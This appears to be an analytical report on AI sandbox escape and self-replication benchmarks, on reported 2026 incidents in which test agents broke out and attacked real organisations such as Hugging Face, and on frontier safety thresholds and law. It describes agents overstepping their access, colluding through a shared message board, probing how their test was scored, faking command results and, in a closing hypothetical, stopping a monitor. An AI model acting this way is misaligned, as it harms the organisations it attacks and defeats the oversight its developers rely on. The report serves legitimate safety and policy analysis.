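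Failure at one token budget also does not prove that a model cannot do a task. The smooth rise in SandboxEscapeBench is an average over many different weaknesses. A model may fail to exploit a particular weakness until it has enough tokens to finish the work, and then succeed regularly. A test stopped just below that point would record only failures. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against ruling out a vulnerability because no run succeeded at a given budget.

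Small samples make the problem worse. Five failures in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%, by the same calculation that Li and colleagues applied to five successes. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model cannot escape should at least give it as many tokens and attempts as a determined attacker would pay for, and publish those limits with the result.

### Keeping copies running

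An agent with an ordinary account can usually arrange to restart on the same machine. Running on other machines is harder. Almost any computer can run a copy of the harness, but if the model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can refuse the copy's requests. To run without the provider, an AI system would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), hardware powerful enough to run them, and either money to pay for that hardware or stolen access to it.

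UK AISI tests these steps with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. UK AISI tested five leading models on the first version. They could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but struggled with the identity checks that financial services require. UK AISI concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they were improving rapidly.

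UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows rapid improvement on 11 of the 20 task groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at early steps, such as obtaining computing power and money, and had more trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

The 60% is a success rate on simplified tasks, not the chance that a model will copy itself across the internet, which UK AISI considered unlikely under real conditions. Where possible, the tasks use simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors. A real attempt would also have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. If it had four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success and only one try, it would succeed about 13% of the time. That chance would be higher if the agent could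 retry and lower if it faced alert security staff.

UK AISI designed RepliBench mainly to support claims of inability. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but success on all of them would not prove that it can. When the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, the results were good evidence of inability. Once the best success rate passed 60%, the case for inability depended on the later steps, where models still failed often, and the lesson about computing budgets applies to those failures too. The figures also stop in summer 2025, before the release of Opus 4.5 and later Mythos Preview.

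## What happened when AI systems went beyond the access they were given?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenAI reported smaller incidents that summer.

### What OpenAI's agents were allowed to do

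The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving secret text, called the flag, from a target machine.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a container with a shell and no direct internet connection. It installed software through a package service, an internal server that downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies. Many agents shared one login to this server. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

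Nobody asked the agents to attack anything outside the test. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. Their access was at the second step of the ladder, running code in a disposable sandbox. But they could all reach a server that had the internet connection they lacked.

### Six weeks of warnings

On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages through the service. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections around that time.

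On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service, and one of them created a permanent account there. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders only then found the account and took the service offline.

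OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new board. The main model had been trained while the old board was running, and wiping the server did not undo what it had learned.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The clearest example is the run that the on-call staff allowed to continue although they already knew that agents were using the service to communicate and reach other parts of the network.

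### The breach

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed on the public internet. It confirmed that the accounts could change data on the site and posted the logins to the board. The next day agents used this access, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to obtain the company's own credentials and run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator access on several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

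In its final count, OpenAI (2026) found that agents had run code on 41 server processes, gained root access on at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. In all, they had used four accounts on four outside services.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents in the attack stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR could not explain this but suspects that some outside process killed them (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion before then or soon after, and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

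OpenAI took longer. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal network started an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies discovered they were tracking the same stolen credentials. This was nine days after agents first ran commands at Hugging Face.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, blocked its agents' outgoing connections and removed the package service from the test environment. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down, but six days later it found one more version still in use.

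### Why so many agents joined in

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the board and about 1,300 agents' transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

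OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

Most of the systems had started with a task they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack with the specified flaw. If that is right, models had probably reached some "correct" answers by unintended routes.

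According to METR, the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. This explanation fits the transcripts better than OpenAI's first account, which was that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would examine how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

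Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. A few refused and left the board. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That is a fair description of how the agent behaved, but it had still broken into a company's servers.

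METR's findings have an unusual weakness because the transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The two organisations agreed on the investigation's seven questions. Six closely followed questions METR had already published, and METR added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour, at OpenAI's request.

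### Three companies breached by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where it could look, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

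- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials Claude then used. The registry removed the package automatically after about an hour.
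- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, so the breaches went unnoticed for up to three months. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything. Anthropic found the cases itself within a day of starting to look and halted all its cyber tests on 23 July.

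The open internet connection was therefore granted access, but Claude gained its access to the companies' systems.

### A public post and a British test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI gave it a sandbox and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions said to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen and used the method.

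After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and replayed some of the situations. The monitor still missed a few actions, all of which OpenAI rated as low severity. In one, commands had begun to hang, and the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the attempt timed out. Such a command could also stop a monitor that runs under the same account as the agent.

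UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and Out-Law reports that it did not explicitly tell them what they were forbidden to do with it. AISI also disabled some of the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten of 122 runs across seven models, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5, and the other two came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used what AISI called potentially deceptive behaviour to try to get its code into a stranger's software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

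The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to UK AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. It therefore began after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. On the last day, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

These cases differ from an earlier one in which Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave its sandbox. Gold reports for CNN in *What went wrong* that the model got out and then emailed an Anthropic researcher, although it was not supposed to be able to. Because the model was told to try, its escape gives little evidence of whether it would have left unasked.

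### Faulty tests or willing models?

Anthropic considers its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Incorrect instructions had misled its models about where they were. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University made a related point to CNN about OpenAI, whose sandbox was never fully cut off from the network. AISI also accepts part of the blame, saying that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

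Faulty set-ups explain much of what happened. Impossible tasks account for most of the activity on OpenAI's message board, and every breach by Claude depended on an open connection. But faulty set-ups do not explain why agents continued once they had reason to stop. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and did not reconsider, which makes its false belief a weaker excuse.

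The other reading is that the models were ready to exceed their task whenever that seemed to help. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called the breach real evidence that misaligned systems will "essentially commit crimes" without strong safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company judged the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings as training went on. In one case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no control for this. The agent gave itself root access to change the time, and the training process rewarded it.

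That example makes the two readings hard to separate, because a broken task in training can produce a model that is ready to break out of a later test. Fixing the later test would not make the model any less ready to break out.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the model the same and changed the set-up. With the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by more than a factor of 100. The result strongly suggests that set-ups matter, although the technical report calls a similar finding for OpenAI's coding agent preliminary. The reduction is less reassuring when agents share what they find, because even if 700 attackers became seven, one of the seven could still post a working login for the others.

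Models also behaved differently from one another in the same set-up. On the GitHub task, earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met the same restrictions. In AISI's test, only two of the seven models acted against real targets. Both results suggest that behaviour depends on the model as well as the set-up, but a model may stay inside its sandbox only because it cannot find a way out.

A better test would give several equally capable models an impossible task, an explicit ban on using outside systems and an easy way to report that the task is broken. If faulty tests are the main cause, nearly all the models should report the problem and stop. If many still use outside systems, the models themselves are ready to exceed their access. Researchers should also count how often a model realises that a target is real and continues anyway, because confusion cannot excuse those runs. Outsiders cannot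 run this experiment on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI has closed off access to it. METR could read the model's transcripts but could not question it.

### Which access mattered

| Incident | What gave the agents a way out | What got them into other systems | Administrator or kernel access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The package service's internet connection | Exposed logins, then the company's own credentials and flaws in its software | Administrator rights widened the breach |
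| OpenAI's own cluster | Flaws in the package service | Keys left over from the earlier attack | A kernel flaw gave root on one machine |
| Claude's three breaches | An internet connection left open | Weak passwords, exposed credentials, a package that others ran | None reported |
| The GitHub post | A weakness in the sandbox | It posted to a public site | None reported |
| UK AISI's test | Internet access given on purpose | Nothing, since the attempts failed | None reported |

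Network access and credentials mattered more than kernel access in nearly every case. The Hugging Face breach allows a nearly direct comparison. On 9 July, two agents gained root on the virtual machine around their sandbox. One tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It reached the internet only through the package service, as other agents had done the day before. OpenAI's account of the breach describes no kernel flaw.

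Kernel access did matter in the attack on OpenAI's own cluster, which the company treats as separate. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to get from a container to root on the host machine, and from there to other machines. The same day, agents running on a different model found key material that the earlier attackers had left in storage. They used it to create new administrator credentials and then took control of the cluster. They could create a new credential at any time, so they did not need persistence in the usual sense.

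Administrator rights also let agents falsify the record of what they did. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. All the fakes it found were small trials, and the most advanced method required the agent to get out of its container first. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. However, the transcripts still showed the steps that prepared each fake.

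## Which thresholds have developers and governments written down?

OpenAI already had a written policy on dangerous models when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Such policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or halt. They began as voluntary commitments, but the EU's AI Act has required frontier developers to have such a policy since August 2025, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026).

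### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has a High and a Critical level. The cybersecurity levels, which matter most for control of a computer, refer to zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about).

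| Cyber level | What the model can do | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
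| Critical | With tools but no human intervention, develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems; or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only "a high level desired goal" | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions. Most of the duties apply before release at the High level but during development at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The difference matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

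OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI puts the abilities closest to control of an operating system on a second list, called Research Categories, which it does not consider ready for firm thresholds. One of these categories, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, describes a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, pay for its own operation and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The definition excludes models that rely on abilities tracked in other categories, such as hacking. OpenAI would make the category a tracked one if a model met the definition, but the framework does not yet attach any safeguard to it.

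Another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, includes sabotaging safeguards and colluding with the models that monitor an AI system. Only models already rated High or Critical in a tracked area must have safeguards that withstand such sabotage. A model that was good at disabling its monitor but mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research would therefore not trigger any requirements.

### The tiers of 2026

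In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, but the new policy has a much lower bar for harm, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and to some internal models if the risk comes from getting around oversight.

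Its three cyber tiers add little to the earlier levels. A tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or material help with known attack methods. Tier 2 largely repeats the High level, and tier 3 repeats the Critical level almost word for word.

The loss-of-control tiers are new. OpenAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The category also includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them.

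| Loss-of-control tier | Work the model can do | How well it evades oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complex tasks with several steps, below expert level | It deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Complex, sustained tasks at about the level of a human expert | It reliably escapes detection in a variety of tests, including when a monitor reads its reasoning |
| 3 | Most complex projects, better than the best experts and alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it has escaped human control |

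OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. No tier has a fixed consequence. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests that approximate the dangerous ability. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached the threshold, then adds expert testing and outside evaluations before making a "holistic judgment". It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is right because a larger computing budget can change the results considerably. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

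The loss-of-control tiers measure how well a model could evade a working monitor, so they are little help in assessing a model that can escape and is not monitored. They would have been a poor guide in July, when the Hugging Face agents were out of OpenAI's control for days. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, which is hardly the stealth that tier 2 requires. They went unnoticed partly because, as OpenAI later acknowledged, its monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

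### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise similar to OpenAI's Critical rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". The cyber level concerns how much a model helps with high-impact attacks. A separate set of levels covers models that might work against their developers. A model reaches the first level in that set when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. OpenAI's third loss-of-control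 tier uses much the same two criteria, awareness and stealth.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each developer writes its own risk tiers, which should be defined by model capabilities and may also include a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk.

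The Code lists a model's affordances, including its access to tools and computing power and the degree of human oversight, among the sources of risk. A developer therefore has to consider a model's shell access when assessing risk, but that access does not move the model into a higher tier.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, also leaves the thresholds to developers. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. There are four kinds:

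- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

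The Hugging Face breach fits none of these easily, so an agent could take over a company's servers without causing a reportable incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and although agents faked some of their own transcripts, it is debatable whether this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the breach. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the frontier act. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure and constantly watched. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that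 the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

No court has yet tested the allegations, but if California wins on the claim about misleading assurances, a developer that breaks its own published voluntary safety policy could be liable for misleading people.

Security guidance for agents, such as the NCSC's interim advice, deals more directly with operating-system access than either law does. But it describes good practice for agents in general and does not specify levels of access that require special approval.

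### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Nolan, safety experts soon claimed that OpenAI had skipped one of the safeguards the High level requires, protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use.

OpenAI replied that this safeguard was not required. It interprets the requirement as applying only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

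The dispute comes from the layout of a table in the Preparedness Framework. One column describes the risks of a High cyber model. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears there, in a passage about models that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring and so damage OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The next column lists the safeguards, including one against misalignment with no condition attached.

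OpenAI's reading is possible, because the safeguards are supposed to address the risks listed beside them, and this one clearly addresses the risk that carries the condition. But most people would not read the list of requirements that way. The reading would also, awkwardly, make a firm requirement depend on long-range autonomy, an ability with no firm threshold. Long-range autonomy is a Research Category, which OpenAI uses for abilities that no one can yet measure rigorously, or that threaten other safeguards without directly causing harm.

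OpenAI says it sometimes treats a model as over a capability threshold when it cannot rule that out. It was less cautious about the long-range autonomy condition, where it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability. The two standards can give opposite answers from the same evidence.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had raised the February complaint. After the Hugging Face breach, the group's Tyler Johnson told Nolan that, whatever was true of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model behind the breach "clearly has long-range autonomy". His argument is strong, because the framework defines long-range autonomy as carrying out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a person directing it, and the breach fits that definition closely.

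### Did the Hugging Face breach show Critical ability?

Johnson also thought that a plain reading of the framework put the Hugging Face models at the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI agreed, at least about the unreleased model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. If the model was at the Critical level, OpenAI's promise to halt development applied to it.

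Nolan asked OpenAI this question in July. The company did not answer, saying only that it was reviewing an unprecedented incident and would publish a technical report.

OpenAI's later statements imply that it did not consider the breach to have reached the Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents, at High. In September, OpenAI described a different model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical, so it had not put the unreleased research model at that level either. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the breach fell short of Critical.

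The case against OpenAI is weak under the first of the two Critical conditions. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the software of a few organisations, not in "many" critical systems. Johnson himself pointed out that "all severity levels" could require more serious flaws, such as ones that give kernel-level access. The evidence would not meet that requirement either, because the only kernel flaw the agents are known to have used, on OpenAI's own cluster, was already public.

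The second condition does not mention severity or require many targets. The agents were trying to find out how their test was scored, and they planned and carried out the break-in themselves. Whether the attack met the condition is still debatable for three reasons. Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, because some customers had left their logins on the public internet. The strategy may not count as novel. And the threshold describes what a model can do, while the attack involved about 700 agents that shared their findings, so one agent might not have managed it alone.

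The last objection is the weakest, because anyone with enough computing power can run 700 copies of a model. A threshold that ignores groups of agents would miss the main danger of this incident. On the published evidence, OpenAI could not easily have ruled out that the second condition was met, and its own cautious practice would then have favoured treating the research model as Critical. The opposing view is still defensible because OpenAI has not defined "hardened" or "novel".

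### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI applied the cautious standard to Astra within weeks. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws in doing so. OpenAI gives no percentage for the second set in its text.

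Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and it got from an ordinary account to root on the operating system. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score because the flaws were new and the targets were real software, but it is again a matter of judgement whether they amount to "all severity levels" in "many" critical systems.

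OpenAI planned to release Astra soon afterwards and limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company argued that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

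The trap is a sensible test because it recreates the conditions of the July breach. But a model that detects the trap would also leave it alone, and OpenAI ran and reported these tests itself.

### The training pauses

The pauses did not follow the designation in the order that the framework suggests:

| What OpenAI held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
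| Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Possible Critical ability | From 7 August until each workload complied |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra | New requirements for security and alignment | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got past network isolation on 20 September | 11 days, according to OpenAI |
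| GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | Still an example of a model held back on 18 November |

OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it officially called Astra Critical, so the designation itself did not stop any run then under way. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Once a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is narrower than Fortune's description of the framework as committing OpenAI to a pause at that level. OpenAI writes the standard and decides when it has done so. Some Astra training that met the new controls continued in August, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company had specified a Critical standard by then or was still developing one.

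OpenAI paused in September after a boundary failed, and no threshold seems to have prompted the decision. The failure was probably a better trigger than any of the written ones, because it did not depend on the disputed meaning of "hardened" or "novel".

OpenAI later said that this pause had hurt it competitively and that it had not known whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks but, according to TechCrunch, said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents.

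### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way because models were reaching the Critical levels, and that most of the document dated to 2023.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by mid-November. Its *Safety* news page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, including an update to its rules for model behaviour, but no new framework. The April 2025 thresholds therefore still seem to apply.

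OpenAI has published parts of what may replace them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard aspirational and was still working on a framework to codify it.

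In late November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each of N successive words or word fragments the probability p₁, p₂ and so on, then

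perplexity = e^(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. A lower number is better.

Perplexity is a strange basis for a safety threshold, even though it is easy to measure and falls fairly smoothly as models improve. It stays the same whether a model has no tools or root access to a thousand servers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

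### Are any thresholds written in operating-system terms?

Most of the thresholds described here depend on what a model can do, such as finding zero-day flaws or evading a monitor. None uses administrator rights, kernel access or persistence as its trigger. California's reportable incidents mostly depend on outcomes, such as injury or death.

Some thresholds come close to naming operating-system access. OpenAI's category for self-replication includes surviving and resisting shutdown, which would normally require persistence. The risk that OpenAI attaches to its High level is that a model can bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", which may require administrator rights. Operating-system terms also appear in the evidence, since Astra's path from an ordinary account to root on a test machine helped to justify its designation. The evidence that counted was Astra's ability to gain root, so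 a weaker model would not have reached any of these levels if OpenAI had simply given it root on the company's production servers.

OpenAI's working rules since the breach take access into account. Its August monitoring rules apply only to training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier models now train without live internet access, in sandboxes that restrict their privileges and virtual machines that separate them from the host. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Models in internal use can have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure. The first review therefore works as a permission threshold, although OpenAI defines it by the stage of development rather than by what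 the model's account may do.

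## Should the threshold rest on what a system can do or on what it is allowed to do?

Justifying a good threshold takes the same steps whether it measures a model's abilities or limits its access, and working through those steps shows what each kind of threshold leaves out.

### From a harm to a rule in six steps

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities that would let a model follow one. A full justification must also cover access, testing, a margin for error and a response. Suppose a company lets an agent clean up its servers at night with nobody present, while a separate program, the monitor, blocks dangerous commands.

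The justification for a threshold begins with a harm, in this case that the agent deletes customers' records over a weekend and the company fails to stop it. It also requires deciding how much of that risk is acceptable, which developers tend to leave vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance and advised it to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

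The harm begins when the agent mistakes live records for old copies and tries to delete them. The monitor blocks the command, but the agent treats the block as a fault, finds the monitor in the list of processes, stops it and repeats the command. Nobody receives an alert, because the monitor was the program that sent alerts.

A stop can also fail without any sabotage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses a hazard-analysis method from engineering to list the ways this can happen. Some stop mechanisms need the controlled process to cooperate, so an unresponsive process can delay its termination indefinitely. A stop may also come after other automated systems have picked up the harmful output, or it may interrupt an operation halfway and corrupt the data.

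The path requires both ability and access. The agent has to work out what blocked it and find the right process, which is easy for a model that can use a shell. It also needs delete rights on live records, a session that nobody is watching, and an account that can stop the monitor. An agent that shares its monitor's account can stop the monitor, but one whose monitor runs as root must first gain root access. Whether the path requires a mediocre model or a very strong one therefore depends on a setting that an administrator can change in a few minutes.

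Evaluators have to test this in a simulation, because no company would try it on live records. An evaluator could put the agent in a virtual machine with fake records, have a monitoring program block its task, and count how often the agent shuts the program down. The test measures the agent's ability if the evaluator orders it to shut the program down, and its inclination if the evaluator leaves the choice to the agent.

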